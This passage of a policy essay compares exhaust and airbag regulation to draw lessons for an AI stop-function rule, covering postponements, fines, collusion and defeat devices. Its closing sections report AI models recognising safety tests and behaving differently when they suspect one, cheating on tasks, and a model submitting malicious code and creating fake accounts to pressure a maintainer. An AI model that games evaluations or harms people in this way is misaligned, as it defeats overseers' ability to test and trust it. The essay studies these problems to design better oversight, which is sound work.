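Gerard and Lave argue that the airbag was no harder or more expensive to adopt than the converter. They attribute the difference to politics and to how the two agencies carried out their rules. In Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the argument, the EPA needed an act of Congress to grant delays, whereas the highway safety agency could change its own deadlines, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting the airbag rule.

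Coleman's decision supports this explanation, since the exhaust law did not let the EPA suspend a limit that it thought companies could meet. But the exhaust deadlines moved too, in 1973, 1974, 1975 and 1977, and a company that bet on delay would have been right each time. The requirement that applied in the meantime seems at least as important. Most carmakers needed catalysts on most of their cars to meet the interim exhaust limits. When the department postponed the airbag rule, manufacturers could keep selling cars with ordinary seat belts.

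A strict deadline can also be hard to believe. The blog post *Regulator credibility* quotes a book chapter that says Gerard and Lave suggest Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Clean Air Act. Congress had left the EPA few options, and the most drastic was to shut down the industry. General Motors and Ford invested heavily under the same law, so they evidently took the threat more seriously than Chrysler did.

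Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat technology as a "black box". A few airbag cars in 1973 did not mean the technology was ready for every car, particularly when carmakers and suppliers had to develop it together. To examine the technology itself, Lee and colleagues counted American patents that companies applied for between 1968 and 1998 and later received. They searched by keyword and patent class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. This left 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on safety.

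Their statistical model predicts the number of patents in a year from three things:

expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × log(earlier compliance cost) + *c* × all automotive patents + year effect)

Compliance cost is the estimated spending on the required devices one or two years earlier, used as a proxy for how strict the rules were. The count of all automotive patents accounts for years in which the industry was inventing more overall. The year effect captures anything else specific to a year. If regulation encourages invention, *b* should be positive, or the year effects should rise as deadlines approach.

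For safety, *b* was positive and statistically significant. It was also significant for airbags alone, but not for seat belts, which were already an established technology. For emissions, *b* was not significant. Lee and colleagues point out that the model averages over the whole period, including the 1980s, when spending on converters was high but Congress was not tightening the limits. The year effects for emissions were positive in the 1970s and 1990s, when Congress was tightening them, and peaked one to three years before new limits took effect.

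The year effects are weaker evidence than they may look, because they also capture anything else that happened in those years, such as the oil crises. The cost measure is also a problem because it can reflect earlier invention. Spending on converters jumped in 1975 because they already existed. The safety results also include effects from 1965, although the stated data begin three years later.

*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), a companion study of exhaust patents alone, also concludes that the standards led to invention, and that they led to more of it at American companies than at foreign rivals.

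The patent study does not settle the dispute with Gerard and Lave, because a count of patents does not measure how hard a technology was to develop. Both sides can perhaps accept its most useful result, that the airbag rule appears to have encouraged invention even though few drivers got an airbag until the late 1980s. If so, the rule succeeded at forcing technology but failed for years to get it into cars. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study that credits market demand for the eventual adoption, but manufacturers also had to install some form of automatic protection from the 1987 model year, so the effects of demand and regulation are difficult to separate.

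Another explanation is that California could set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country, so carmakers had to try new equipment there first. Airbags had no similar testing ground. Volvo and Saab introduced the three-way catalyst in California and nearby western states because rising Swedish costs were hurting their American sales and they wanted a technical advantage. General Motors and Ford followed with limited numbers of their own. California's regulators published the Volvo results while Congress was debating whether to weaken the nitrogen oxide limit. Volvo was about to sell the technology in California, which made it harder for other carmakers to tell Congress it was impossible. Dexter thinks the car's success probably helped to keep national limits tough.

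### What two cases can prove

Lee and colleagues overstate how comparable the exhaust and airbag rules are when they call them as close to an ideal "natural experiment" as a historian could want. The industry and the period were the same, but the technologies and tests differed. The converter saved fuel once engineers had retuned the engine, and drivers hardly noticed it. The airbag was a visible extra cost, and seat belts offered much of the same protection to anyone willing to wear them. The exhaust rule set a limit that laboratories could measure from the start, whereas a court rejected the test dummy specified in the airbag rule. Any of these differences might have produced different results even if the agencies had had identical powers.

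Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference contributed, but they do show that some things are possible. An agency with discretion can suspend a requirement that it believes companies can meet, as Coleman did. Companies can develop a technology under a deadline that later moves. A company's statement that it cannot comply is poor evidence by itself, since Ford was ordering converters while it argued for a suspension.

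The comparison with vehicle rules provides very little evidence about deadlines for something that needs a scientific discovery. When the EPA set its 1975 limits, chemists had known for years how to oxidise exhaust over a catalyst, and the open questions were about durability and fuel. Drafters shouldn't set a date for stop functions that nobody yet knows how to achieve, such as proving in advance that a capable system won't resist being stopped.

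### Postponing an AI stop rule

The two histories differ on four choices that the drafter of an AI rule also has to make.

| | Exhaust limits | Airbags before 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could postpone | The EPA for one year, then only as Congress allowed | The department, by changing its rule |
| On what evidence | Four conditions, including an independent study | No fixed conditions |
| For how long | One year at a time for the EPA | No limit |
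| What applied meanwhile | Limits that usually required a catalyst | Seat belts |

H.R. 9917 would put CISA in much the same position as the Department of Transportation. CISA would have to reissue its rule every year, and the bill sets no conditions for dropping a difficult function from the next version. A court could demand reasons, as in *State Farm*, but that case took almost two years from repeal to judgment. A better arrangement would let CISA tighten the rule whenever it had grounds to, but postpone any one function only once. Further delay would need a vote in Congress.

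Congress also gave the carmakers extra time, and it might do the same for AI companies. The advantage of this arrangement is that the duty takes effect unless Congress acts, so the companies have to win a vote to stop it. But a legislature can also be too generous, as the European Union was when it postponed the AI Act's stop-button duty without imposing a weaker version in the interim.

The evidence for a postponement should come from the official test. Ruckelshaus complained that carmakers had used different test procedures, often failed to describe the cars and seldom explained their adjustments. An AI rule could avoid this by requiring developers to run the regulator's stop test regularly from the day the test is published and to report every result. If a developer then asked for more time, the regulator could compare its results with those of its competitors.

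The regulator should also be able to demand results from companies that have not applied, as the EPA did. For AI, these would include cloud companies, chipmakers and the smaller firms that sell safety tools, some of which may be in the position Engelhard was in. The regulator should check developers' claims against the resources they committed. A company that claims to have made every effort to develop a stop for resistant systems should be able to show how many people and how much computing power it assigned to the work.

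An independent technical body should publish its own assessment before the regulator decides, as the National Academy did. Before relying on a forecast, the regulator should publish its method and let companies and outside researchers challenge it. Bazelon's extra 30 days would be a short delay for that scrutiny. The statute should also allow postponement only if the technology isn't ready. Fear that customers will dislike a stop function may be a good reason to redesign it, or for the legislature to reconsider the rule, but Coleman's decision shows that this fear can easily become a reason not to act.

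One year suited the carmakers because they introduced new models annually. For stop functions that only need engineering, such as halting every copy on a developer's own servers, six months or a year should be plenty. For those that still need research, two years might be fairer. These figures are guesses, and the regulator's published list of remaining steps would be a better guide. An applicant should have to name the step it has not completed.

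Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a factory, so the EPA had to decide long before it could know who was right. AI developers can change their software much faster, so a regulator could wait until a few months before the deadline, when test results would be more informative. Makers of chips with a built-in lock would need closer to two years' notice.

The interim limit may be the most important choice. Suppose a rule requires that models ignore a genuine stop order in fewer than 0.1 percent of uses, and the regulator postpones the requirement because no developer can demonstrate this by the deadline. In the command-line tests by Biyani and colleagues, with a signature check available, the failure rates of seven models ranged from zero to 11.7 percent. Three of them would have met an interim limit of 1 percent, and the developers of the other four would have had to improve. If the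 regulator instead set the limit at 12 percent so that every company could pass, it would reward the slowest developer, and the others would gain nothing from having done better.

For the same reason, a postponement should normally cover the whole industry. International Harvester asked for a suspension for only its own vehicles, and the EPA objected that the company could then undersell competitors that had paid for emission controls. The court refused the request and moved all light trucks into a separate category with its own limits. An AI regulator might similarly separate small operators from leading developers, but it should not give one leading developer extra time while its rivals pay to comply.

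Some stop functions have no percentage target that an interim rule could lower. For example, if developers, operators and cloud companies could not agree in time on a common channel for stopping agents, the interim rule could require each developer to connect its largest customers first and run a drill with them. Those customers would then have a working channel before the full deadline, and other companies could copy it.

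## Set penalties that make research cheaper than delay

A deadline encourages research only if a company expects missing it to cost more than trying to meet it. The U.S. House bill H.R. 9917 would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for violating the shutdown rule and up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. Whether $2 million a day is enough to encourage research depends on what the research costs, how likely it is to succeed and whether the company believes the government will collect the fine.

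### One company's calculation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay for research into a missing stop function. The research costs *C* and raises the chance of having the technology by the deadline from *s*₀ to *s*₁. The chance without research isn't zero, because someone else may invent the technology and sell it. Installing the technology costs *K*. A company that misses the deadline owes a fine *F*, which the government enforces with probability *e*. The company's expected costs are:

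without research: *s*₀*K* + (1 − *s*₀)*eF*

with research: *C* + *s*₁*K* + (1 − *s*₁)*eF*

If *eF* is greater than *K*, research is the cheaper choice when

(*s*₁ − *s*₀)(*eF* − *K*) > *C*

The term *eF* − *K* is what the company saves by installing the technology instead of risking the fine. If installation costs more than the expected fine, the company has no reason to look for a design, because it would not install the technology even if somebody gave it the design.

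A year of fines at $2 million a day comes to $730 million. The other figures are illustrative. Suppose research costs $150 million and raises the chance of success from 20 to 70 percent, and installation costs $100 million. Research then pays if 0.5 × (730*e* − 100) is more than 150, where *e* is the company's estimate of the chance of enforcement, so *e* must be about 55 percent or more. If the company expects to be less than 200 days late, research does not pay even when enforcement is certain.

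The $2 million is also a maximum, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply, among other things, when setting the amount. Suppose the Secretary halves the fine for companies that did the research and failed. In the example, research then pays once the chance of enforcement reaches about 42 percent. But if a company can get the same discount by submitting an impressive plan, the fine is effectively $365 million for everyone, and research never pays. The discount should therefore depend on the same proof of effort that companies would need for a postponement.

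A fixed fine also weakens as companies grow. The yearly maximum is nearly one and a half times the revenue of a company at the bill's $500 million threshold, but only 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $73 billion. The cost of installing a stop function may also grow with the company, because it includes any sales lost by making the product slower or less convenient. In the example, research stops paying altogether once installation costs $430 million, which is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $43 billion. A maximum set as a share of revenue, as in the EU AI Act, would be better.

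### When companies watch one another

A regulator will find it much easier to fine a company if a competitor has met the same requirement. If nobody has met it, every company can say the rule was impossible to meet, and the regulator would have to punish the whole industry.

Suppose there are two companies, and the chance of enforcement against a late one is 90 percent if its rival complies and 30 percent if neither does. A rival that does research still has only a 70 percent chance of complying, so the chance of enforcement is 72 percent when the rival does research and 42 percent when it waits. With the earlier figures, one company's expected costs are:

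| | Rival does research | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company does research** | $378 million | $312 million |
| **Company waits** | $440 million | $265 million |

Each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so they could settle on either research or delay. If both delay, each pays $265 million, compared with $378 million if both do research, so they have a motive to agree to delay.

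Delay is harder to sustain when there are more companies. With four companies and the same figures, one would find research worthwhile even if the other three waited, because there is nearly an even chance that at least one of those three will get the technology from somewhere else. This is mildly encouraging for AI, which has a handful of large developers. But the calculation assumes that the companies' chances are independent, and they may all fail together if the technology depends on a scientific discovery that no one has made. It also assumes that one compliant company is enough to make the government act.

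Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1980s. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled a technology-forcing rule whose regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance. According to the summary by Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, an industry that chooses its research jointly has reason to invest too little if the regulator doesn't know what the industry could invent. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, finds that several levels of investment can each be self-sustaining when firms expect rules that prescribe what each must do, much as in the table.

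In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer describe companies that refuse to make an irreversible investment so that the regulator has to void the rule. They show that a pollution tax may not solve this but tradeable permits can, even if nobody trades any. Presumably this is because a company without the technology would need to buy permits, which would become expensive if every company delayed. Permits suit pollution because it hardly matters which car emits a gram of exhaust, but they are a poor fit for stop functions, since a single system that nobody can stop might cause the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

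Puller is more optimistic about competition. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, companies do research, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the companies compete for customers. A company that innovates may face a stricter standard as a result, which discourages research. But the stricter standard also raises its competitors' costs, perhaps by more than its own, which encourages research.

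With a single company, only the effect that discourages research remains. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research unless the regulator can commit to the standard. Regulation achieves 98 percent of its possible benefit with that commitment and 83 percent without it. With two competing companies, it achieves 99 percent without commitment. Puller chose the numbers for illustration and warns that the results are sensitive to them. The model also assumes that companies know what their research will produce, which is hardly true of research into AI systems that resist shutdown.

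The result depends heavily on whether the inventor can keep an advantage. If competitors get 40 percent of the benefit of a company's research, each company does half as much research as before, and if they get 80 percent, research stops.

### Two cases of collective delay

The American "smog" suit of 1969 accused carmakers of agreeing to remove this kind of advantage. Fifteen states gave the details in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), alleging that the companies had agreed to install pollution controls only on a common date. According to the states, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 model year before equipping cars sold outside California with positive crankcase ventilation, a device that feeds engine fumes back to be burned. The states said the companies could have installed it nationally for 1962 and that at least some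 had been willing to.

The states also alleged that the companies jointly appraised outsiders' patents and insisted that if one of them got a licence, the others in their patent-sharing agreement should get equally good terms. That would have made it hard for an outside inventor to get carmakers to bid against one another.

No court tested these claims at trial. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a federal grand jury spent eighteen months on the matter without indicting anyone, and that the companies settled without admitting liability. The crankcase device already existed, so even if the allegation is true, the companies delayed installing a technology rather than inventing one. The alleged agreement on patents is more relevant to technology forcing.

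Better evidence comes from Europe, where the companies acknowledged their part. Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A larger tank allows more cleaning between annual services but takes up more trunk space. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated their tank sizes and the distance between refills, according to the letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The Commission objected that this could limit how much the cars cleaned their exhaust beyond the legal requirement, but it did not find that the companies had agreed to break the emission limit.

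In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a car as compliant only if it meets the emissions limit on the road, and more than 70 percent of the diesels in their data did not. They estimate that the tanks for exhaust-treatment fluid averaged 16 litres and would have needed another 13 for the cars to comply.

A carmaker could have fitted a small tank on its own and taken customers from competitors with larger ones. Alé-Chilet and colleagues therefore reason that the companies must have acted together to lower their expected penalties. Acting together would spread the blame, give competitors with small tanks little reason to report one another, and make a small tank look less suspicious to inspectors. A national government might also hesitate to punish an industry that employs so many people. The researchers estimate that coordination cut the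 three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on the scenario.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of how *e* changes with competitors' behaviour, but it is indirect because Alé-Chilet and colleagues infer the penalties from the companies' choices. In one of their scenarios the industry would have complied without the agreement, and in another it would have broken the limit anyway. BMW Group maintains in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were always well above the agreed sizes. Trucks already used the technology, so the case is about avoiding enforcement and provides little evidence about whether companies would jointly hold back an invention.

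### Breaking a common delay

An outside supplier can disprove the claim that a rule is impossible to meet, as the catalyst maker Engelhard tried to do in 1972. In AI, this would work best for the parts of a stop function that don't require access to a developer's model. A security company could build a system for sending signed stop orders between businesses and demonstrate it with two or three of them. It could not easily show that a leading developer's unreleased model accepts a stop order, so the regulator could require developers to give qualified outsiders supervised access for such tests.

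A competitor that gains from a strict rule can have the same effect. DuPont invested more than $400 million in replacements for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then supported an international phase-out that would hurt less-prepared manufacturers. Whirlpool developed more efficient refrigerators and lobbied for tighter standards. A vice-president at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought regulation could be used "to their competitive advantage". Puller sees both companies as trying to raise their rivals' costs, though neither example proves that they did the research for that reason.

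An AI developer with a good stop function might do the same, especially if hospitals, banks and governments wanted to buy it. H.R. 9917 would make this harder, because it would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. The regulator should at least publish a list of the companies that pass the stop test, so that customers can choose them and everyone can see that the requirement is achievable.

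One company could shape the rule to suit itself. The oil company Unocal gave California's regulators its research on cleaner gasoline in 1991 without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulators adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. A developer that offers its method as the basis for an AI stop rule should have to disclose its patents and licence terms first.

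Safety methods ought to spread quickly, but free copying removes much of the reward for inventing them. Paid licences on published terms seem a sensible compromise. Public funding would probably work better for methods that a developer can't protect, such as a training technique that employees take to their next job.

Developers will also need to cooperate on some things, including a common format for stop orders. In its letter, the European Commission saw no reason to pursue the carmakers for standardising the AdBlue filler neck or jointly developing dosing software, since neither appeared to make exhaust cleaning less effective. By analogy, AI developers could share a message format and test methods but should not agree on how reliable a stop needs to be or when to introduce it.

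The revised American settlement made a similar distinction. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed lawful joint research but prohibited agreements to delay installation or to refrain from filing individual statements with regulators. Puller adds that companies in a joint research venture should remain free to do their own research, since otherwise the venture could become a way to slow everyone down. A stop rule could include all of these conditions.

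With rewards, the government doesn't have to punish anyone. If a company receives a reward *R* for complying, research pays when (*s*₁ − *s*₀)(*eF* + *R* − *K*) is greater than *C*. In the two-company example, a reward of about $95 million would make research worthwhile even if the other company waited. Instead of paying cash, the government could buy AI services only from developers that pass the test, or give a large contract to the first that passes. This would matter less to a developer that sells mostly to consumers, and the government would have to resist buying the best model even if it hadn't passed.

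Competition authorities also reward the first company to report a secret agreement. Daimler revealed the European cartel and paid no fine, while the others were fined a total of €875 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021). H.R. 9917 would count voluntary disclosure in a company's favour when a fine is set, but it does not provide immunity. Even full immunity would not help if developers delayed without discussing it, because there would be no agreement to report.

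Limits on sales can hurt a large developer much more than a penalty of $2 million a day. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and expects a tenth of that from a new kind of agent. Keeping the agent off the market would cost it about $5.5 million a day in revenue, although it would save some running costs. If a competitor passes the test first, the company may also lose those customers permanently. H.R. 9917 lets the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief", which might include a limit on sales, but a company could reasonably doubt that it would.

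The threat of a ban on everything an industry sells is not believable, however, as Leventhal recognised in the exhaust case. *Regulating the Automobile* (Heywood, Jacoby and colleagues, 1977) describes American carmakers in July 1977 preparing 1978 models that they could not legally sell. "Naturally, the law will be changed, even if at the last minute," it predicted, and Congress changed the law that August. A government that relied on a few AI developers would face similar pressure, and the developers would warn that foreign competitors would take their customers.

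A narrower limit would be easier to enforce. The regulator could let companies keep selling models that met the previous requirement and block only new products that lack the stop function, such as agents that work unattended for days. Customers would keep the services they already depend on and miss only the improvement. The block would still be hard to maintain if every developer failed to comply, so it should enforce an interim standard that at least one developer has already met.

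The regulator could charge a fee to developers that meet the interim standard but not the full one. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, a manufacturer of heavy trucks or engines that missed certain limits could keep selling them by paying a fee meant to remove its cost advantage over competitors that complied. An AI fee could depend on how much computing power a developer uses to run models that fall short, so that it grows with the business. It should start at no less than compliant developers spend on the stop function and rise every few months, because developers could save money by paying the fee indefinitely if it stayed below the cost of compliance.

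## Guard against compliance on paper

Higher penalties for failing a test also give companies more reason to pass it without achieving its purpose. A test covers only some of the conditions in which people use a product. If good performance costs money and nobody measures it outside the test, a company can save by providing it only during the test. The temptation is especially strong with diesel engines, because the settings that use the least fuel tend to produce the most nitrogen oxides. A manufacturer that relaxed its emission controls on the road could lower customers' fuel bills and still pass the laboratory test.

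### Truck engines on the highway

In the 1990s the EPA tested heavy truck engines in a laboratory, on a cycle that imitated stop-and-go city driving. Long-distance trucks, however, spend most of their time at a steady speed on highways. By then computers controlled the engines, and according to the EPA, manufacturers programmed those computers to switch to a fuel-saving mode outside the test conditions. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's vehicle office, said in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that the computers registered timing, speed and temperature, and that nitrogen oxide emissions doubled or tripled when these stopped matching the test. EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* reports 1.3 million such engines from seven manufacturers.

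The EPA came across the problem while collecting data for a planned regulation, according to *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017). Leo Breton, an EPA engineer, had invented a portable instrument for measuring exhaust from a moving vehicle. His colleagues drove a couple of trucks around Virginia with the instrument on board and saw the emission controls behaving unexpectedly. At about the same time, an engine manufacturer sent the EPA data on odd emissions from its competitors' engines.

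The trucks emitted two to ten times the limit on the road, but the early portable instruments were not accurate enough for a court. The EPA therefore made manufacturers bring in engines and ran them on the official test cycle, then on slightly altered versions of it. The results were very different, and the agency thought a defeat device was the most reasonable explanation.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law and said the EPA had known about their designs for years. They settled in October 1998 largely because they could not sell engines without the agency's certificate. A vice-president at Mack complained that the EPA had "held a gun to our head" by threatening to withhold certificates for 1999. The companies made about 95 percent of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States, so the agency could hardly have withheld certificates from all of them for long. The threat still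 worked, perhaps because if only one company had refused to settle, it would have lost sales to the others.

The penalties came to $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine, though the law allowed fines of $25,000 or more per engine. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the companies would also spend $109 million on environmental projects and meet the 2004 emission limits 15 months early. They expected to spend more than $1 billion in total. The chairman of the House Commerce Committee put the excess pollution at 12 million tons, according to Transport Topics' *Bliley Raps EPA Over Diesel Pollution*, which makes the penalty about $7 a ton. Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000) reported that his committee also called the EPA "grossly negligent" for keeping a flawed test. The committee had a point, since the test obviously left out highway driving.

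The EPA then adopted "not-to-exceed" limits, which cap emissions over a wide range of speeds and loads, and added portable measurement to its official checks. Engineers at West Virginia University (2002) developed equipment, routes and procedures for road testing under the settlement. But the limits became mandatory only with the 2007 models, and the case did not end the practice. Cummins, one of the seven companies, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion to settle claims about defeat devices in other diesel engines, according to Local News Matters.

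### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Volkswagen's diesel cars had one set of engine instructions for the laboratory and another for the road. The road version recirculated less exhaust, changed the timing of fuel injection and, in some models, sprayed less urea into the exhaust. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the limit in cars with two-litre engines and up to nine times the limit in three-litre models, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and roughly 11 million worldwide.

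American regulators were unlikely to catch this themselves, because diesels made up less than 1 percent of the market and they did not pick them for in-use testing. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that employed He and Jin, wanted to compare how well diesel controls worked in different countries. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars under ordinary conditions with portable instruments on board, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes. A BMW stayed well within the limit, but two Volkswagens did not. A team from the university had already measured truck exhaust before the 1998 settlement, according to Fox Business' *Exposing emissions problems not new for West Virginia University team*.

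The results came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to a defeat device for another sixteen months. It blamed a technical fault and in December 2014 recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and still found high emissions. They also ran one part of the official cycle over and over, which does not happen in a normal test. Emissions kept rising even though the exhaust system was hot enough to clean them.

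Volkswagen had no convincing technical explanation. It confessed on September 3, 2015, after California and the EPA said they would not approve its 2016 diesels without one. The threat to withhold certification had again been more effective than the threat of a fine. For several months before that, Volkswagen's recall had looked like an attempt to correct a fault.

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to settlements worth $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back two-litre cars. In January 2017 it accepted another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each American car, compared with the truck manufacturers' $64 an engine. By then the affair had cost Volkswagen more than $23 billion in the United States and Canada.

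A week after announcing the violations, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle using any driving pattern reasonably expected in normal use. A company could no longer be sure of passing by tuning a car to a known sequence of speeds. The European Union added a compulsory road test for new car models in 2017.

### Policies and officers in place of results

A company can also adopt policies, offices and procedures that look to inspectors like obedience to a law, whether or not they change anything. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how they responded to civil rights law. The law forbade employment discrimination but did not specify what employers had to do about it. Many employers wrote anti-discrimination rules and opened equal-opportunity offices, which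 officials could see but which left managers free to hire much as before.

Edelman expected this response where a law is vague, where it focuses on procedure more than results, and where enforcement is weak. Courts can make it worse. *When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 study of federal discrimination cases by Edelman and several colleagues, found that judges had increasingly accepted the existence of such structures as a sign of compliance. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something hard to observe. Whether a stop would work on a resistant AI system is very hard to observe, so a judge might well accept the company's shutdown office as a sign of compliance instead.

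Some compliance structures do change outcomes. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades for *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making particular people or committees responsible for the outcome did considerably more. A stop rule could similarly require a named executive to sign the test results and answer for them.

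In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which American factories kept their promises to find and report their own violations of the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, so self-policing still depended on inspectors. Factories with poor records, which most needed to police themselves, were less likely to follow through.

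H.R. 9917 meets Edelman's conditions fairly well. It requires companies to "maintain" capabilities it barely defines, and mandates verification only after an emergency order. A company could respond by appointing a chief shutdown officer, writing a long manual and holding an annual training day. These might all be useful, and an official could quickly confirm that they exist, but that wouldn't show that the company has the required capabilities.

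### Drills that exercise the easy case

A test can mislead even when nobody cheats, because the product tested may be in better condition than those in use. Chrysler's 1975 cars met the national carbon monoxide limit only if mechanics adjusted the carburettor very precisely. Turning a screw a twentieth of a turn too far raised emissions substantially, but the correct setting made the engine idle roughly, so mechanics had a reason to change it. The car Chrysler submitted for certification was perfectly adjusted. According to He and Jin, a less sensitive design with an air pump would have cost $50 more, and Chrysler was already using it in California.

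An AI company's drill could be like that car. Staff would know the date, and they would probably stop a public model on a quiet afternoon, with every network connection working, and record an excellent time. Such a drill on ChatGPT would have missed both of OpenAI's problems in July 2026, which involved unreleased models and a little-used version that nobody had listed. The faults and hidden copies that a good test procedure includes would make a drill harder only if the company cannot choose which ones it faces.

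### Models that suspect a test

AI adds a difficulty that Chrysler did not have, called test recognition, in which an AI system infers that it may be under evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

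A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic therefore has a narrower measure, the share of records from its own tests in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. This was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a regulator would need to know. Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) that other companies' models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can recognise tests too.

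Evidence on the effect is mixed. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment with a task that invited cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when an opening sentence described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

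*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. A false description moved the results the opposite way from a true one. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, since peralice's sentence revealed something about what the benchmark measured. But a regulator can't assume that tests always make models look safer than they are, or correct all results by the same amount.

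A simple calculation gives an idea of the worst case. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *r* of trials and always stops when it does. In the other trials, and in real use, it fails to stop at a rate *f*. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − *r*) × *f*

If *r* is 96 percent and *f* is 10 percent, the measured rate is 0.4 percent, and the model satisfies a 1 percent limit while failing one real order in ten. If it passed 300 trials without a failure, it would have suspected nothing in only about 12 of them. Twelve successes support an upper limit of 22 percent on its failure rate when it suspects nothing, not 1 percent. Examiners would need about 7,500 trials to get 300 in which the model suspected nothing, and they might not be able to tell which those were. The real situation is probably better, because many models obey stop orders whether or not they suspect a test.

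### Nobody need have intended it

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. An AI system could learn to do something similar without anyone planning it. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and developers then train them further on automatically graded tasks. A model that behaves well mainly when it is likely being graded may score as high as one that always behaves well. AI risk researcher Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' own benchmarks.

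A case from 1995 resembles this more closely than Volkswagen does. Cadillac owners had complained about stalling, so General Motors programmed 470,000 of the cars to burn a richer mixture when the heating or air conditioning was on. Both were off during the official test. When EPA tested the cars with the climate control running, carbon monoxide reached 10 grams a mile, against a limit of 3.4. The car's computer changed the mixture in response to the climate control, without detecting whether the car was being tested. General Motors still paid an $11 million penalty and recalled the cars, after EPA investigators found records showing that its technicians had known about the emissions.

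With an AI model there may be no such records, and an inspector who searches the code will find no instruction to detect a test. A rule that bans only deliberate defeat devices would therefore miss the problem. A better rule would define the violation by its effect, whatever the cause. If a model obeys stop orders markedly less often in use than in the official test, the company would have to report and correct the difference. Deliberate concealment could carry a heavier penalty.

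A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. A model that makes this mistake might treat a genuine stop order as part of an exercise.

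Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that examiners treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knew the situation wasn't real. This seems right for stop tests, but good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

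### What an outside review could see

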